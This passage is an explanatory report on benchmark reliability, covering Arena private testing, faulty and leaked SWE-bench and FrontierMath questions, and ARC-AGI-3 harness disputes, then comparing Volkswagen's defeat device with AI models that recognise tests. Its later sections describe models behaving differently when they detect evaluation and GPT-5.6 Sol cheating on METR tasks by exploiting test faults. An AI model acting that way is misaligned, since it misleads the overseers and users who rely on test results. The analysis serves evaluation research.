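The current rules allow private selection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model, with no stated limit apart from the system's capacity. The Arena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw a variant during the test. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a version dated 30 April, has almost the same rules. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to ban withdrawals, publish every score and limit each provider to a small number of variants, for example three at a time, but it has done none of these.

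The Arena has made two other useful changes. If a developer privately tests a model and then releases it, the Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. In 2025 LMArena promised to require 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies to every developer but has no stated minimum. The Arena also now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

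Hays and colleagues point out that new votes can remove the bias due to luck, provided that the private votes don't count towards the public ranking. The rules don't cover this. If the Arena counts both sets of votes, a 22-point bias from 1,000 private votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. If it counts only the new votes, the expected bias is zero. Either way, the developer keeps the prompts it collected and the part of the gain that came from picking a better model.

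The rules also address what Meta did. A developer that wants a ranking before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Developers can still benefit from releasing near-identical models publicly. Hays and colleagues simulated this with Arena scores from 1 January 2026, assuming that the scores were exactly right and that visitors voted as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For some models, adding one identical copy raised the higher-ranked of the two by seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as the coding leaderboard. The simulation does not show that developers actually do this.

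As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If a model then scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it, the Arena would lower the higher score to match the other. Submitting two copies of a model would bring almost no advantage, because the developer would have to rank them before seeing the votes. However, a good model could lose points if one ranked above it was unlucky.

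None of this work establishes how common private selection is now. Yang and Chen note that the number of private variants is still not public. In the Arena data they examined, most neighbouring models near the top were too close to separate statistically, even without allowing for hidden entries. Two gaps were large enough to pass an ordinary test, but only one would still be convincing if the higher-ranked model were the best of 27 private variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list before seeing any results.

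## Leaked, faulty and revised questions in AI benchmarks

Unlike the Arena, most AI benchmarks have an answer key, and some of the answers may be wrong. The questions can also leak into training data. If the benchmark's owner corrects the key, old and new scores no longer measure quite the same thing.

### How hidden tests grade a program

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests how well models repair real software. Its problems come from 12 public Python projects, whose programmers had already fixed them. For each problem, the model receives the written report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It does not see the programmers' solution, known as the gold patch, or the unit tests, which are short programs that run parts of the code and check the results.

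Software then runs two groups of unit tests on the model's version. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed before and after it, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This is cheap and needs no human judge, but it can go wrong in two directions. A model can solve the problem and still fail, because the tests require a detail that the report never mentioned. It can also pass without being able to solve the problem, because it saw the solution in training or because the tests check too little. Let v be the share of tasks the model can really solve, a the chance that the tests reject a correct solution, and b the chance that the model passes a task it cannot solve:

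$$\text{score}=v(1-a)+(1-v)\,b$$

Suppose v is 0.70, a is 0.10 and b is 0.20. The score is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69 per cent, which is close to v only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the next model is no better at programming but has seen more of the solutions, so that b rises to 0.50, it will score 78 per cent.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tests in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model launches came to include scores on it as standard. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

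OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report didn't contain. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One of these came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The report described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The other seven had assorted faults.

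OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that o3 often failed, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to all 500. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they were bound to be concentrated in that group. If the engineers were right about the 82 problems they judged faulty, at least 16.4 per cent of the whole set is faulty. The other 362 problems probably contain few tests that are too strict, since o3 regularly passed them, but they could well contain tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures cannot reveal.

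The 82 faulty problems also help to explain why progress slowed. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record. That limit is approximate, because OpenAI called the problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. Even so, a gain of a few points on this benchmark would have been poor evidence of better programming.

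### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI first suspected a leak when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not explicitly requested in its report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software concerned. The model had apparently learned this from material about that later release.

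That kind of leak can happen even if nobody trained the model on the benchmark. A model trained on public code and release notes will learn the solutions to old problems. But when a programmer asks for a new feature next week, its release notes won't exist yet, so success on old problems is weak evidence of how well the model would do.

To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the report, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it should not have known. A judge model rated each reply from no contamination to strong contamination. Because GPT-5 could have given the solutions away, a second judge checked the cases rated strong for hints from GPT-5.

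All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix when given a fragment of one report. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini recited details of a report and the corrected line of code when given only the problem's ID.

These examples are strong evidence that the solutions had leaked, but they don't show how much the leak raised scores. OpenAI said it had evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it gave no figure and did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. Even a figure could overstate the leak's effect, because short, famous fixes are probably easier both to remember and to work out. A better measurement would compare each model's success on old problems with its success on equally hard ones that programmers reported after its training had ended.

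### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. A contamination check of both benchmarks had found fewer and milder leaks in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. By then the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

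OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of those tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1 per cent of the public set. Both percentages leave out any faults that the filter missed.

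This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The two reviews differed most on this fault, so the number of tasks that a model can pass with an incomplete fix is especially uncertain.

A score of 80.3 per cent is surprisingly high for a benchmark with that many faults. Leaving aside the lenient tests, about 23 to 25 per cent of the tasks are broken in ways that should make a correct solution fail. If these tasks were all impossible, no model could score much above 77 per cent. Some models must therefore have met requirements they were never given. They may have guessed them from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill, or they may have already known the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding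 test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes.

The broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise, however. Even if a model had gone from failing all 249 to passing them all, that would account for 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 came from tasks in which reviewers had found no fault. Some of that gain may also come from leaks, but models probably became much better at this kind of work.

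### An auditor that competes

OpenAI had an interest in the result of both audits because it sells coding models, which these benchmarks rank against its rivals' models. A developer gains if a benchmark on which it has stopped improving is discredited, and also if the industry moves to one it prefers. The choice of problems for the first audit also favoured finding fault with the benchmark, since reviewers who study a model's failures will mostly find reasons to excuse them.

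Several facts count against this. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so it was criticising its own work. It began its account of contamination with its own model, and it withdrew its advice about SWE-bench Pro within five months. The examples come from public code, so anyone can check that the report about type hints doesn't mention `get_annotation`.

There is good evidence of serious faults, but their exact number rests on the judgement of OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI's selection of problems made sense for explaining why models were failing, but it was poorly suited to estimating how many questions were faulty. Another organisation could check the count of faulty questions by reviewing a random sample, including problems that models pass, without telling the reviewers which models had passed them. With a sample of 138 of the 500 problems, it could estimate the fault rate for the whole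 set to within about seven percentage points.

### FrontierMath, a private test corrected in use

SWE-bench problems leak because they are public. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, was meant to avoid this. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, are at research level.

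Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* acknowledges OpenAI's support for the project. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch then said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

The access matters more than the money, because a developer that keeps such a promise can still learn which kinds of problem to practise, much as the portal contractors did from their rehearsals. The held-back problems are a better safeguard than the promise. If a model did much better on the problems its developer could see than on equally hard held-back ones, Epoch would have evidence of a leak.

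In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after people had checked them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. The online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru gives a breakdown that fits these totals.

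| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

An error rate of 42 per cent is high, but these problems are very hard to check. Few people can solve them, and the mathematicians who can are busy with other work. The errors may have stayed hidden until models could give well-reasoned answers that differed from the answer key.

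The revision could still have introduced errors or bias. A rise in scores is not evidence of bias, because correcting a wrong answer key normally raises scores by giving credit to models that had the right answer. But a review limited to the problems that models fail would be as one-sided as OpenAI's first audit. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistake as the models being tested and replace a correct answer with a common wrong one. Epoch's human check guards against this as long as the mathematicians work out the answer themselves before they see the AI reviewer's.

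A revision is easier to trust if reviewers can identify each fault without looking at any model's score. The same applies to changes made during a hardware test. Scores from the two versions also need to stay separate, and somebody should run the older models on the new version, so that readers can see how much of a rise comes from the correction. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly the same. The stable rankings are some evidence against favouritism, because corrections designed to help one developer would probably have moved its models up.

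Because the problems are private, only the benchmark's owner and people the owner gives access to can check the corrections. Publishing all the problems would let anyone look for errors, but models could then learn the answers. Epoch could let outsiders check some of the corrections by publishing the 12 problems it removed, which the benchmark no longer uses, along with its reasons for removing them.

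Faulty questions can also help show whether a model has seen the answer key. An independent solver has little reason to arrive at somebody else's wrong answer, so a model that often matches mistakes in the key has probably seen it. OpenAI reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. On the corrected set of 43 problems, that means missing about one. On the original 50, the same score would have required credit for at least 18 of the 19 problems that contained errors.

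### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model may remember

Even a benchmark with good, unleaked questions can give one model two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, without instructions. Later levels are harder and count for more.

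The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. If h is the number of moves a typical successful human needs for a level and m is the number the model takes, then:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{m}\right)^{2}$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The rule also limits the extra credit for using fewer moves than the human. Humans can complete every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public ones under this rule.

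ARC Prize designed the games partly because it believed that models had been trained for its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which use puzzles on grids of numbers. It found "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt included neither the colours nor the benchmark's name. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not that it had seen the private answers. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them until few test puzzles were new to it. ARC Prize did not claim to know whether anyone had done this on purpose.

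For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private games different from the public ones. It uses 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models, whose developers must agree not to keep the data. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private games to look for leaks. But the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. Until this contradiction is resolved, the difference between the two scores will be hard to interpret.

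### The dispute over the harness

The harness is the software around the model during a test. It controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize wanted official scores to come from a very plain harness, because its early tests had shown how much a specially built one could raise scores. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one designed by researchers who had studied some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0 per cent with and without that harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the higher score partly measured their intelligence.

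OpenAI objected that the plain harness distorted the result. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. This lowers the score under ARC's rule, because repeating experiments uses more moves and the rule squares the ratio.

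OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because they match how people use the model.

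François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal.

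When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results on the same day. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private tasks for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

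| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are each the best of six runs. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences within a column may be due to chance, and low effort might not score below no effort in a repeat run. But the Provider Adapter was ahead by more than 35 points at every level, which chance can't plausibly explain.

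ARC Prize argues for keeping both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize expects a future system with general intelligence to succeed in those conditions. The other harness measures what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim they showed human-level general intelligence.

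Readers can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra still led by 55 points when both models used the same harness. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap came from Astra's change of harness.

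Whether the higher score is gaming depends on the setup customers will use. The memory features are available to any customer and contain no hints about the games, so 99.9 per cent is the more accurate figure for a company that will run Astra with them. A buyer whose software discards the model's reasoning should expect a score closer to the lower figure. The 97.1 per cent that Opus 4.6 scored with the researchers' harness is less useful to a customer with a new problem, who would not have the researchers' strategy.

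Equal conditions also include equal spending. ARC Prize's policy limits every semi-private run to $10,000, but its results page lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for Astra's 12 runs. The foundation may not have updated the policy. If it still applies the limit to other models, Astra had a larger budget for reasoning than they did.

OpenAI also changed five scores on its launch page after publication, according to a Fortune finding reported by The Next Web. It first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8 per cent for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, then changed it to 78 and later to 83. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise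 a published figure.

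## Diesel cars and AI agents that respond to the test itself

Volkswagen's engine software detected when a government emissions test was under way and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Unlike a harness, which changes a score from outside the system, this software was part of the system being tested.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model, a government has to approve it based on tests. The European Union calls this type approval, and in the United States the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate. The manufacturer submits its test results and describes every device that alters how the emission controls work. Some of these devices are legal, such as software that weakens the controls to protect the engine from damage, if the manufacturer discloses and justifies it. A device that weakens them in normal driving without such a reason is a defeat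 device, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

### A published driving cycle

In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the conditions are standard and public so that an independent laboratory can run the test fairly. But a manufacturer that knows the exact conditions can write software to recognise them.

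Volkswagen began designing diesel cars to cheat American emissions tests in about 2006, according to the statement of facts it accepted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice. Supervisors had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the new American limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still attract enough buyers. Engineers therefore gave the software two modes. One kept emissions within the limit when the software recognised the official driving cycle, and the other made the emissions controls much less effective the rest of the time.

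Running the controls fully all the time would have had drawbacks that buyers noticed. The larger engines would have used more of the urea solution that removes NOx, which meant a bigger tank and a smaller boot. In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the smaller-engined cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. If they were right, customers could not have driven the car as certified for long without breaking it. The engineers responded by making the software better at distinguishing a test from ordinary driving. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

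### What the road measurements found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for five routes. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

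The same two cars had passed on the rollers at a California state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in its laboratory test. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the engines were already warm when the road tests began, and a warm engine should emit less.

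The gap did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The third car, not one of the Volkswagens named in the plea agreement, stayed at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hills. Real driving is harder than the laboratory cycle, so even a car without cheating software can emit more on the road. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three cars.

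California's regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation and running tests of their own. The company's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device two weeks later.

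The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that about 482,000 cars had emissions of up to 40 times the standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 vehicles, including those with larger engines. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

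### Road tests in European type approval

European officials were preparing a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones to cover 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of the European Commission's working group on adding real driving to type approval.

The European Union began requiring the road test for new models in September 2017. A portable instrument measures the exhaust while the car drives in ordinary traffic, so the software has no fixed pattern of speeds to recognise. The law at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, and later 1.43 times, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Diesel cars approved under these rules have generally emitted much less NOx in traffic than earlier models. The rules limit the temperature, altitude and mix of roads for the test, so a manufacturer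 can still concentrate on conditions within those limits.

### What recognition does to a score

The Volkswagen software is a simple case of a more general problem. Suppose a system fails at rate f₁ when it has recognised a test and at rate f₀ when it hasn't. Let r be the share of test cases it recognises, and s the share of ordinary use that it mistakes for a test. If the recognised cases are otherwise like the rest, the test understates the failure rate in use by:

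$$(r-s)(f_0-f_1)$$

The test misleads only if both factors differ from zero. A system that recognises every test but behaves the same way outside tests gets an accurate score. Volkswagen's software had r near 1 and s near 0, and it behaved very differently in the two modes, so the laboratory result was almost useless for predicting how the cars would perform on the road.

The factors may be smaller for an AI model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations and in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 30 per cent of the tests and never mistakes a user for a tester, the measured rate is 3.8 per cent instead of 5. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is 1 per cent.

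### How often models recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. It can arise without anyone programming it, because the system trains on text that includes many exams, benchmarks and discussions of AI testing, and test questions often look different from what users type.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites 2025 work by Needham and colleagues in which leading models told tests from ordinary use better than chance. But as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt. The question itself may prompt the recognition.

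Testers can instead search the model's output, including any written reasoning, for statements that it is being tested. They can also look for a corresponding pattern in the numbers the model computes internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did both with six open-weight models. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, repeating each prompt three times, and had another AI model rate the outputs for signs of awareness.

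*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Forkast, a news site, reports a result for GPT-6 Astra from Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI models for deception.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models | Outputs with any sign of awareness | 0.17–6.1% |
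| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with an internal signal | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns with stated awareness | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Samples showing awareness | 41.1% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the testers counted different things on different prompts. Even the two figures for Mythos Preview have different units. A transcript contains many turns, so if each turn had an independent 7 per cent chance of showing the signal, about 30 per cent of five-turn transcripts would show it at least once.

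The measured rate of test awareness also depends on how strictly researchers count it. Most of the signs in the six open models were weak or ambiguous. Heidari and colleagues found explicit awareness, or reasoning about how to adapt to the test, in at most 0.2 per cent of any model's outputs.

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself gives better evidence of change. Heidari and colleagues did this with Olmo, a family of open models whose developers also publish versions from intermediate stages of training. In the larger Olmo model, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness was 0.9 per cent before the developers trained it to answer questions, 3.4 per cent after they trained it on example answers, and 6.1 per cent at the end of training.

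Anthropic described its later models similarly but in less detail. It said that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and in its card for Mythos 5 it called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Stated and unstated recognition

The breakdown for Mythos Preview shows that the two methods disagree too often for either to be a reliable check on the other. The internal measure alone indicated awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns, the text alone in 0.8 per cent, and both in 0.3 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. A tester who only read the text would have found about one in seven of the clear cases. The internal measure missed about three-quarters of the turns in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

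The open models gave a similar result. Heidari and colleagues built their internal measure from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the model as talking to a real user and the other described it as talking to an AI evaluator. At its best, the measure could distinguish test prompts from real users' messages in every model, but it hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen internal pattern did as well or better.

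The measure may partly detect style, because the test prompts came from exams and honesty tests, while the other prompts came from ordinary chats. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern as the models were writing, the models mentioned tests more often. The pattern is therefore related to evaluation awareness, even if it is a poor detector of it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

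Recognition rates are only the first factor in the formula. Evidence on the second suggests the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between conditions for only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, though it thought the trend worth watching.

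A more direct experiment is to weaken the internal pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of doing this with that model. The model became modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while most other results hardly changed.

Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may misbehave more in real use than in tests, as the Volkswagens did. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model notices a harmful request. It would then suspect a test just as often when a real criminal made the request, and the test result would still be valid. In the formula, s would be close to r for that kind of request. To decide between the two explanations, Anthropic would need to know how often the model suspects a test when real users make harmful requests.

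A tester who doesn't know the size of the effect can still work out the worst case. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure imply a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised 29 per cent of the tests, and the tester discards those as uninformative about its behaviour in use, the remaining 710 raise the limit to about 0.42 per cent, which is a tolerable loss. If the model recognised all of them, a clean record would be no evidence about ordinary use. But this calculation requires a reliable count of the recognised tests, which existing methods don't provide.

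Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model because its output so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. OpenAI drew a milder conclusion about Astra. In a correction added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

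### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also respond to the way a test is scored. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the chance of success falls to one half. Sol's estimated time horizon depended mostly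 on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards the four attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. At that task length, the curve would be below 50 per cent under the first rule and above it under the last.

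The rules also measure different things. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the model did not do the work. But that rule underestimates what the model is capable of, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier, and the horizon comes out too long. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving tasks when it only exploited a fault in the test.

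METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so it would normally have reported 11.3 hours. But it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour figure depends on how much cheating METR detected, because it scored any cheating it missed as success. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

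METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge whether Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account, though METR said their review did not change its conclusions.

Testers need to choose the scoring rule before they see the results. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would fall below that threshold under one rule and above it under the other two, based on the same runs. Whoever chose the rule afterwards would in effect be choosing the outcome, as DNDO could when it decided to use its Phase 3 data. The plan should also specify how testers will identify cheating and how many attempts they can discard before the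 test counts as having no result.

The choice of how to score cheated answers matters much less when cheating is rare. After publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. It marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For a version with several agents working together, it found 11, removed the leaked answers and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Running the questions again is the better method where it is practical, because it shows whether the system could have found the answer properly.

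### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

At Volkswagen, people decided to deceive the regulators. Supervisors approved the software over some engineers' objections, and about 40 employees later deleted thousands of documents. The AI measurements can be explained without any such decision. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones inside the Olmo models before the developers had trained them to answer questions, so learning to predict text may be enough to produce the distinction. Recognition rates can't settle whether a model can itself intend to deceive. The gap between test and use matters equally to someone relying on the score whether or not anyone intended it, but a developer who didn't create the gap has less to hide and more reason to help measure it.

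Volkswagen's software was also much more stable. It applied the same written conditions every time, and repeated laboratory tests of the two cars gave similar results. A model's recognition of tests varies from prompt to prompt and can change during training or with the reasoning effort. A rate measured on one version with one set of prompts may therefore not apply to the next version or to different prompts.

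The cause was easier to inspect in the cars than in AI agents, at least once investigators had the engine software, because it was a definite piece of code. Contag and colleagues, helped by technical documents that car enthusiasts had circulated, could read the conditions that switched the controls and wrote a program to search for them. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 copies of engine software from an eight-year period. They stress that exhaust measurements alone would almost never reveal such a device. In a learned system, the distinction between test and use is spread over a very large number of settings, and researchers so far have only rough internal signals of it.

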